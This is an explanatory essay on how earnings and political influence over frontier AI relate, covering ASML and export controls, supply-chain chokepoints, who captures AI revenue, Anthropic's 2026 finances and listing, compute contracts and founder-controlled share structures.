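# Economic returns and political influence over frontier AI

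## Returns, influence and the companies that build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems and rely on a long chain of suppliers for chips, machines and materials. Some members of that chain earn enormous sums. The companies, people and states that earn the most may not be the ones that decide what happens to the technology. Money and influence can each lead to the other, but it is also possible to have only one of them.

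ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, shows that a country can be home to a very profitable supplier without having much political influence over its sales. It is the only company that makes machines for EUV lithography, which prints the smallest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML (2026) reported a net income of €9.6 billion for 2025. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and so had the formal power to set the terms for sales to China, but those terms came largely from the US government. Dutch officials blocked the first EUV sale to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In 2023 the US government restricted two older ASML models on its own, arguing that they contained American parts. When the Dutch government took over that licensing a year later, its rules copied the American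 wording, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian version of a Reuters report.

### What counts as a return

An economic return is what an actor earns from AI. In public debate, people treat four different figures as this return, and those figures can lead to opposite conclusions.

Revenue is what customers pay a company, and ASML's was €32.7 billion in 2025. Profit is what remains after costs, and the amount depends on which costs are subtracted. ASML's gross profit, which subtracts only the cost of producing what it sold, was €17.3 billion. The company spent €4.7 billion of that on research and development, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and its net profit after the remaining expenses and taxes was €9.6 billion. Market value is the price investors put on the whole company. It moves with their expectations of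 future profit, so it can double in a year of flat sales.

Capital raised differs from the other measures because nobody has earned it from AI yet. Investors provide it in exchange for shares or a promise of repayment, and it pays for chips and salaries just as well as profit does. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. That figure is useful for understanding who could afford to build large models, but it doesn't measure whether building them was profitable.

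Economists define rent as earnings above what a supplier needs to keep supplying. ASML kept 52.8 percent of its sales as gross profit, and some of that is probably rent from being the only seller. But gross profit also has to pay for research on the next machine, so the margin doesn't measure rent.

### What counts as influence

Influence here means the ability to change how companies build, release or sell frontier AI, or how governments govern it. It takes at least three forms, and an actor with a lot of one form can lack the others.

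The most familiar form is getting somebody to comply. Political scientists call this relational power: in 1940 Germany got neutral Sweden to let German troops cross its territory. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, turn the idea into something one can calculate with. Suppose a company gets a value $V$ from a relationship with a supplier. The supplier demands something that would cost the company $c$, and threatens to cut it off if it refuses. What the company would be left with after refusing is its outside option, $O$. It complies only if

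$$V - c \geq O$$

so the most the supplier can extract is $V - O$. If a chipmaker earns 100 with a supplier's machine and 70 with the next best one, it will put up with demands that cost it up to 30 and refuse anything beyond that. A threat works by lowering $O$: before the threat, the chipmaker could refuse and keep the full 100. A promise works by raising $V$ instead.

That inequality depends on how much worse off the other party would be without the supplier, not on the supplier's total earnings. In an example from Clayton and colleagues, a threat to keep ASML's machines from China works only as long as China cannot buy or build a close substitute. Leverage is influence that rests on a credible threat of this kind.

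Their definition is also deliberately wider than market power. Economists have mostly focused on a monopolist's ability to charge a high price, but a supplier with leverage can also ask for a promise not to resell, a technology transfer or a change of policy.

Another form of power is the ability to set the rules, or the wider structure within which everyone else chooses. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called this structural power in *States and Markets* (1988). In the central passage, reproduced in Gwynn's *Susan Strange*, she writes that structural power "confers the power to decide how things shall be done". One of her examples was Lloyd's of London. Anyone who needs to insure a very large risk has to accept how that market handles such risks, and Lloyd's doesn't have to threaten them.

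Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. She argued that the generation of scholars who thought the United States had lost its dominance had been looking at the wrong kind of power. Her framework applies fairly directly to AI. A government uses structural power when it applies its export law to foreign machines because they contain its technology. AI developers may be using it too. Strange noticed that control over knowledge may lie partly outside the reach of any state. Segal observes that insight into how the models work sits mainly inside the companies that build them, and that these companies could set technical and safety standards before any regulator does.

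Her critics, Gwynn reports, objected mainly that she ignored international regimes, the agreed rules and institutions through which states cooperate. The objection partly applies here. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching restrictions before the United States extended its own, so its drafters evidently think agreement is worth waiting for. Clayton and colleagues object that such broad concepts of power are very hard to measure.

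Influence can also come from making decisions inside a company. Whoever holds the control rights, the power to make or block a company's decisions by voting or appointing directors, can order a model released or held back without persuading or threatening any outsider. In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) warns that a few individuals, as well as a few companies, hold this power. She blames a series of changes to US state corporate law that favoured insiders.

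### From raw materials to users

The supply chain starts with materials. Japan produces roughly 90 percent of two materials essential to chipmaking, according to *AI’s Economic Winners*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations. These are photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern, and a group of high-performance polymers. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, and Qatar is an important source of helium.

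Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines for the finest patterns. Foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others, run those machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data, and a packaging step that joins the two into one component. South Korea matters most for the memory. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, lists the country's two producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, among the big chip and memory manufacturers, along with TSMC and Intel.

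Most companies that design AI accelerators, the chips built for the calculations AI models need, own no factories. The American company Nvidia dominates accelerator design, and Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative. Cloud companies buy accelerators in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the processing capacity, or compute. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* names three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as the giants of the cloud business. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have become sought-after hosts for data centres because they offer cheap land, energy and willing governments.

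Model developers use that compute to train AI systems and to run them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead in the United States, and DeepSeek is among the best known in China. People, businesses and public bodies then use these systems. CFR cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, with few suppliers and no ready substitute. The countries that control them often do not build frontier models. Google operates at more than one step, so it supplies some of the developers it competes with.

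### The case that the biggest earners decide

Training a frontier model takes advanced processors, specialised staff and a great deal of electricity, and the developer pays for all of it before knowing whether the model will sell. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that these upfront costs favour companies that already own a cloud platform and a profitable business. They can reserve scarce chips for themselves, spread the cost over many products and put their model into software that customers already use. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) similarly criticises large technology companies for carrying their existing market power into AI.

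According to Stanford figures that Marciniak cites, industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. The US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's count, around a thirtieth of what private investors put into AI in 2024. Institutions that cannot pay also lose influence over what gets studied. Marciniak describes an analysis of 171,394 computer-science papers in which large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities lost it.

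The best-known version of the argument linking corporate profits to political power comes from the economist Luigi Zingales. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) observes that some of the largest corporations of 2015 had more lawyers than the US Justice Department, and enough money to capture a majority of elected representatives through donations, lobbying and outright bribes. He describes a loop, which he names after the Medici, the banking family that came to rule Florence. A company uses its profits to gain political power, uses that power to bend the rules in its favour, and then earns still higher profits. If he is right, it makes little sense to study market power and political power separately, because each helps a company gain the other.

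There are signs of the loop in AI. IEP@BU's *Big Tech Is Turning American Capitalism Into a Sovereign Power*, an essay from an institute at Bocconi University, points to technology executives who have bought influence through media platforms and campaign finance. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the 2026 summit of the G7, the club of large advanced economies. ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) describes them being received like peers of the heads of government. This is weaker evidence than the figures on cost. Attending a summit shows that the executives had access, but only a changed decision would show that the access had any effect.

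### The case that they don't

The opposing view is that influence comes from having something others cannot do without, from votes and from law, none of which is proportional to earnings.

The photoresist business is small compared with cloud computing, but chip factories can't run without photoresists. CFR expects several countries to hold this kind of leverage without ever leading in AI development. A founder with special voting shares may also control a company while having a claim to only a modest part of its profits. And a state can give orders to a company far richer than the agency that issues them. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude in its operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as proof that nobody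 has settled whether firms or the state will govern AI in the United States. He thinks there is little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

A defender of the money view can reasonably reply that money can eventually buy most of these things, such as a second supplier, a block of shares or a friendlier law. The disagreement is then mostly about how long that takes, which matters because a chokepoint that lasts ten years can shape a whole generation of AI systems. New chip capacity takes a long time to build. The United States began offering TSMC incentives to build in Arizona in 2020, and TSMC's planned investment there has reached $165 billion, yet CFR expects the US share of leading-edge manufacturing to be only around 28 percent by 2032.

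Profit and leverage can also rise together because they share a cause, which is easy to mistake for one producing the other. ASML earns high margins because nobody else makes its machines, and the threat to withhold them has force for the same reason.

### Three tests

Arguments of this sort don't get resolved unless one asks the same questions about every case. The three most useful questions follow from the inequality above.

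An actor has little influence, however much it earns, if it cannot refuse or if someone else can override its refusal. The Dutch government could refuse ASML an export licence, but it could not make a sale to China go through if the US government objected and had legal control over parts in the machine.

The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, according to IO+. A supplier's own potential losses also weaken its threats, since it will hesitate to cut off a customer whose orders it depends on. Critics complain that the Dutch government has let itself be pushed around despite holding Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage. They may be right about its strength, but using it would mean withholding machines from ASML's own customers, which would be expensive enough to make the threat hard to believe. So far the Dutch response has been diplomatic. *Netherlands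 calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the government's protest in November 2026, and by early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

Whether anyone's conduct changed is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it depends on what the actor would have done anyway. Structural power makes it harder still, because people who have adapted to a rule no longer need to be threatened, so one has to ask who wrote the rule and what it stopped others from trying. When the Dutch trade minister Reinette Klever announced the 2024 licensing rules, she said she had made the decision for the sake of Dutch security. If she would have made it regardless, American influence played no part. The copied wording makes that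 hard to fully believe, though a shared worry about China was probably part of the reason.

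## Who earns money from AI, and how loss-making developers keep building

ASML sells one kind of product and publishes its accounts, so anyone can look up what it earns. Earnings from AI are harder to find further along the supply chain, because cloud companies mix AI with much older businesses and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still private. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which keeps its accounts out of public view, and its chief executive Sam Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic listed in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus first. The best evidence on a developer's finances therefore comes from Anthropic alone, a company that is growing unusually fast.

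| Business | Period | Revenue | Margin | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2025 | €32.7 billion | 52.8% gross | Annual report |
| Amazon Bedrock | Early 2026 | $5.5 billion run rate | About 55% operating | Outside estimate |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 8% operating | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −3% operating | Company filing, unaudited |

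Unlike a gross margin, an operating margin subtracts research, sales and administration, so ASML's margin would be lower if calculated the same way as Anthropic's. The Anthropic figures come from the amended prospectus, which Rijo (2026) reviewed in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Other hardware suppliers also earn a lot from AI. *AI Value Capture*, an analysis by Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put Nvidia's gross margin on its Blackwell servers at about 75 percent and reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

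Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from Anthropic and others through a service called Bedrock. The estimate of Bedrock's margin comes from *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), also for SemiAnalysis. When a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic counts the full price as its own revenue. Amazon collects a fee for the computing plus a share of the sales, so Anthropic's revenue includes a good deal of money that it passes on. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through the Amazon and Google clouds, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Reuters.

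### Who keeps the surplus

A business that pays one dollar for an AI service worth five dollars to it gains four dollars of surplus. The developer, the cloud company, the chip designer and the foundry split the dollar, and each hopes its share will exceed its costs. In May 2026, two analyses reached opposite conclusions about who was benefiting most.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that developers do not capture the money AI generates. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a business has no similar reason to stay with one language model. The business's programmers can switch to a rival by changing a setting, and cheaper open-weight models limit what any developer can charge.

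The developers' own suppliers are much harder to replace. In 2025, AI accelerators took up 9 percent of the output of N3, one of TSMC's leading-edge manufacturing processes. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection of 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have already reserved much of that capacity through multi-year contracts, which a newcomer can't match in any reasonable time.

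They expect much of the remaining surplus to go to organisations that manage to rebuild their work around AI. A tax authority, for example, can use a model to flag suspicious returns, but officials still have to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a slightly better model doesn't help much with that. The United States began spending $27 billion on digital hospital records in 2009, and more than a decade later doctors were spending roughly half their day filling them in.

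Nishball and colleagues disagreed completely, at least about the present, writing that "the AI labs are capturing all the value now". Their argument starts from the cost of a token, the small piece of text developers use to measure and price usage. The best-optimised new Nvidia servers generate about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best-optimised servers of the previous generation, but cost about 70 percent more to own. That cuts the hardware cost of a token to roughly a tenth of what it was. Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus model by two thirds in November 2025 and, by their estimate, still widened its margin.

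They also doubt that competition will take this away. No developer has enough compute to serve the whole market, so a customer who cannot get enough from one has to pay another's price. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving customers had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent within months. Their SemiAnalysis colleagues put it in the mid-60s later the same month, so the level was uncertain even within the firm. SemiAnalysis is also an enthusiastic customer, and its spending on Claude has reached a rate of nearly $11 million a year.

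The two sides agree that Nvidia and TSMC could charge much more than they do. Nishball and colleagues call TSMC's restraint a strategic error, while Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the suppliers are holding back to build a bigger market for later. On either reading, part of the developers' margin exists only because the two suppliers have chosen not to charge more, and they could still raise their prices.

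### The results since May

Anthropic's next results looked good for the developers. In May it had told investors to expect an operating profit of around $559 million for the second quarter, but it made $974 million. Over the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculated that this left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing still left 66 cents.

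Customers don't seem to have been leaving either. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. This is only moderate evidence that customers can't easily switch, since a business can use far more of Claude and still be free to leave.

The 85 cents leave out the cost of developing the models, which become outdated quickly. Versions less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Development therefore looks more like a running cost for Anthropic than the investment it would be for a traditional software company, which can sell one product for years. When OnlyCFO counted half of research and development as a cost of sales, an admittedly arbitrary share, the first-half gross margin fell to about 55 percent. Counting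 all of it would leave roughly 26 percent.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo had already argued that a developer has to put every dollar it earns into the next model, because training costs grow about 2.4-fold each year and rivals catch up with any developer that stops.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted margin that excludes the donation charge and pay in shares. This margin also fell, from 19 percent to 15 percent, largely because short-term compute costs much more than compute under long contracts.

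Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, or about 59 cents per dollar of revenue. Its revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but then fell to about $1.70, based on Epoch AI's figure. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

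That is close to what Garicano and Saa-Requejo would have predicted. Demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked in advance, and much of the gain went to whoever had chips to rent. Nishball and colleagues still look right on the narrower point that developers can charge far more than it costs to run their models. So developers capture a large share of the surplus at first, but competition then makes them pay much of it to their suppliers to stay at the frontier.

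One company's results over three quarters can't settle this, and Anthropic is a slightly awkward test because it may fall under an exception that Garicano and Saa-Requejo allowed for. The exception covers cases where heavy use of a model helps its developer improve it, as more searches once improved Google, and they named coding as a candidate. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute Anthropic's surge in revenue to its coding product, Claude Code. OpenAI sells more to consumers and pays to serve many free users, so its margins are probably thinner.

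### Losses on paper and losses in cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. About $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing agreements, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these agreements were convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it owes those lenders become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

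A developer needs cash to keep operating. According to OnlyCFO, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year, or $3.4 billion after spending on equipment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised about $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

Anthropic has needed outside money mainly for future bills. By November its commitments for compute and infrastructure came to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That year's bills alone, before salaries, exceed its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion.

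### Selling shares

The simplest way to cover a gap is to create new shares and sell them. The buyers receive a claim on future profits, and existing owners end up with a smaller fraction of the company. If investors value the company at $V$ before the sale and it needs to raise $D$, the existing owners give up

$$\frac{D}{V + D}$$

of it. Take a developer that runs a deficit of $15 billion a year. At a valuation of $500 billion, covering one year costs its owners $15/515$, or about 3 percent of the company. At $100 billion the same deficit costs them $15/115$, or about 13 percent.

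The difference grows if the deficits continue. After five such years, if the valuation before each sale stays the same, the original owners of the first company still hold 86 percent of it, while the original owners of the second hold half.

Selling new shares doesn't make existing owners poorer on the day of the sale. Their 97 percent share of a company worth $515 billion, including the new cash, is worth the same $500 billion as before. They lose money if the company spends the cash on something that turns out to be worth less than it cost.

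The most important term in the formula is $V$, which depends on the profits that investors expect in later years. A developer can therefore lose money for a long time if investors believe in its future, while one with a small profit today may find it expensive to raise money if they don't. Expected profit limits what a developer can spend, and current profit matters mostly as evidence of future profit. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, treated the quality of the business as confirmed in June and asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify a price of $965 billion.

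Anthropic's listing shows how cheaply a loss-making developer can raise money when expectations are high. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each and received around $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Including shares sold by existing shareholders, the offering amounted to about 5.8 percent of the company at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At the $380 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in February 2026, raising $79.4 billion would have meant selling about 17 percent of the company. Anthropic had just reported an operating loss, but investors still paid more than the top of its advertised price range, which was $78 according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

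### Renting compute that somebody else pays to build

A developer can sign a multi-year contract with a supplier instead of buying its own data centres. The supplier raises the money, installs the chips and bills the developer as the capacity comes online, and in return it wants certainty. These are the terms of Anthropic's largest contracts with named suppliers, as Tom's Hardware and Rijo describe them.

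| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
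| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it doesn't deliver |

According to 24 Chasa, about 80 percent of the commitments that Reuters counted either cannot be cancelled or must be paid for whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The contracts are rather like debt in that they don't dilute anyone's ownership, but the payments are due even if customers go elsewhere.

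The suppliers often borrow too, and their lenders want security from a company financially stronger than a young AI developer. One company, created for this purpose, bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom, which sells the chips, therefore also bears most of the risk that Anthropic stops making its lease payments.

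Developers have to pay for more flexibility in their computing. Anthropic listed short-term compute first among the reasons for its third-quarter loss. Selling Claude through Bedrock also gives Anthropic flexibility, because Amazon supplies the computing without a long contract and accepts the risk that some of it will sit idle. In return, Amazon takes a share of the sales.

### Suppliers as investors

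Some suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, split between convertible notes and non-voting shares, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon put in another $5 billion soon afterwards and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade.

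The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix joined Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the business partners due to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the November listing. Most such partners hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they mainly want sales and a rising share price.

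A made-up example shows why this suits both sides. A chip supplier buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on chips that cost the supplier $4 billion to make. The supplier gets its $10 billion back, so it has acquired shares priced at $10 billion for $4 billion in production costs. The developer has in effect paid for its chips with shares.

The supplier also reports $10 billion of revenue that it financed itself. Outsiders can easily mistake this revenue for demand that would exist without the investment. If the developer fails, the supplier loses a customer and the value of its investment at the same time.

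Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon is only partly circular. Amazon's promised future investment is a fraction of the $100 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend with it, so customers and other investors will have to supply most of that money. Such an arrangement is more worrying for a developer with few customers, because most of its incoming cash may be from the supplier.

### Parent companies and states

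Developers inside a large company don't have to sell shares to raise money. Google builds its Gemini models with profits from advertising and its other businesses. Its parent company, Alphabet, recorded $5.4 billion of costs outside its business units in the first quarter of 2026, mainly for shared AI research, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues object that this accounting makes Google's cloud unit look more profitable than it is, because the unit collects the revenue from Gemini without paying for its training.

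A parent company wants the model to help its other businesses, and it can redirect resources whenever it likes. Google's researchers draw on the same supply of chips as its cloud customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues doubt that Google is building enough capacity for both.

Chinese developers rely on this kind of support even more. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Part of their return is indirect, since a good model can bring in business for a company's cloud or advertising arm.

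Even the richest parent companies have started raising money from investors, evidently because their advertising profits don't cover everything they want to build. Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that by the autumn Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever.

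State money mostly reaches the leading American developers as ordinary investment. Two state-backed investors, MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore, joined Anthropic's May round and received financial stakes, as did private fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price.

A government with other aims may have to fund a different kind of project. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle-sized powers jointly fund a model one or two steps behind the frontier. Anyone could use the model, so the governments would have an alternative if an American or Chinese developer cut them off or raised its prices. The proposal doesn't aim for the frontier because American private investors put $286 billion into AI in 2025.

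### When the money falls short

If expected profit limits how much developers can spend, those that disappoint investors should have to spend less or raise money elsewhere on worse terms. There is some evidence for this, most of it indirect.

Investors' expectations can change quickly. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. Even at the lower valuation, Anthropic could have raised $79.4 billion by selling about 5 percent of the company, up from about 4 percent. A similar fall would do more harm to a developer worth $100 billion. If it lost a quarter of its value, it would have to sell about 17 percent of the company, rather than 13 percent, to cover a $15 billion deficit, and its need for cash would make investors even more nervous.

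Several companies postponed their listings that autumn because markets were volatile. OpenAI's decision to wait fits this pattern, and Tom's Hardware mentions it alongside widespread worries about an AI bubble. But OpenAI might have waited for other reasons, and a company that can still raise money privately hasn't really reached the limit of its funding.

SpaceXAI develops the Grok models and is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in mid-2026. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that the developer, then called xAI, and Meta were struggling to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources. SpaceXAI now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which would attract any developer. But weak demand for Grok probably also played some part in the decision,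 because a developer with customers queueing for its own models would have good reason to keep the chips. If so, weak sales have helped move computing capacity from a weaker developer to a stronger one without anyone going bankrupt.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the British company EMI as an example of outright failure. EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and the project's chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed rescuing, because it had put all its scanner revenue into staying ahead of competitors. Medical equipment is a different business from AI, but the case shows that a company can have the leading product and plenty of sales and still run out of money.

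Long contracts make such a failure more likely when sales disappoint, since a developer can cut its research plans much more easily than its minimum payments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's third-quarter run rate. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before receiving $79.4 billion from its listing. Together these would cover a little over two years of such payments without any revenue.

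## Who controls AI companies, and when control outweighs profit

According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic's November listing. They got almost no say in the company's decisions. An ordinary share carries both control rights (votes) and cash-flow rights (a claim to part of the company's profits). But a company's charter can give these rights to different people, and most of the leading American AI developers have written theirs that way.

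### How a small stake becomes a majority

The usual method is to issue two classes of shares with the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction $s$ of all the shares, with $k$ votes on each, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder's fraction of the votes is

$$\frac{ks}{ks + (1 - s)}$$

If a founder holds 13 percent of the shares with ten votes on each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has $1.3/(1.3 + 0.87)$, or about 60 percent, of the votes. A founder who holds a fraction $s$ of the shares, with $k$ votes on each, keeps a majority as long as $s$ is larger than $1/(k+1)$. With ten-vote shares, the founder can therefore sell down to just over 9 percent of the company and still win every ordinary vote.

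The founder also bears only a small part of the cost of a decision. If the founder turns down a deal that would have added $10 billion to the company's value, the founder loses $1.3 billion and the other shareholders, who could not stop the founder from refusing, lose $8.7 billion. This makes it easier for the founder to give up profit for safety, but also to give it up out of stubbornness or vanity.

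Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta, where his shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a narrow majority of the votes in the same way, and Alphabet has also issued shares with no votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spread it among several founders.

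In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised the subject at annual meetings. An owner of 13 percent bears at most about $2.3 billion of that. Perhaps a company without a controlling founder would have ignored the activists too, but they would have had a better chance of winning a vote.

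Investors have mostly accepted these terms. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Ritter also found that dual-class technology listings since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that unequal votes help a company, because founders can most easily insist on them when investors already expect the company to do well.

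### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's arrangement is more extreme than Meta's. Seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never exceed 49.9 percent of the vote on those matters.

The Class F share's votes rise with the number of Class A votes. If Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 5 billion Class A shares, that rises to about 15.06 billion. A founder with ten-vote shares eventually loses control by selling them, but Anthropic's founders could each give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent.

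No founder controls the Class F share's vote alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2 percent of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among the Class A votes, which would leave the decision to public shareholders.

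Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven board members, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' vote decides the other three. The largest outside owners, Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

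| Holder | Share of Anthropic after the listing | What the holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | Almost nothing |
| Google | 13.7% | Almost nothing |
| The seven founders | About 10% | Most shareholder votes and three directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four directors |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian article that relays TechCrunch's reporting, and the founders' total comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8 percent if it converted them all. According to Fortune, a contract capped Google's stake at 15 percent before the listing. Class N shares become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer of Amazon's Class N shares would get votes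 that Amazon cannot cast.

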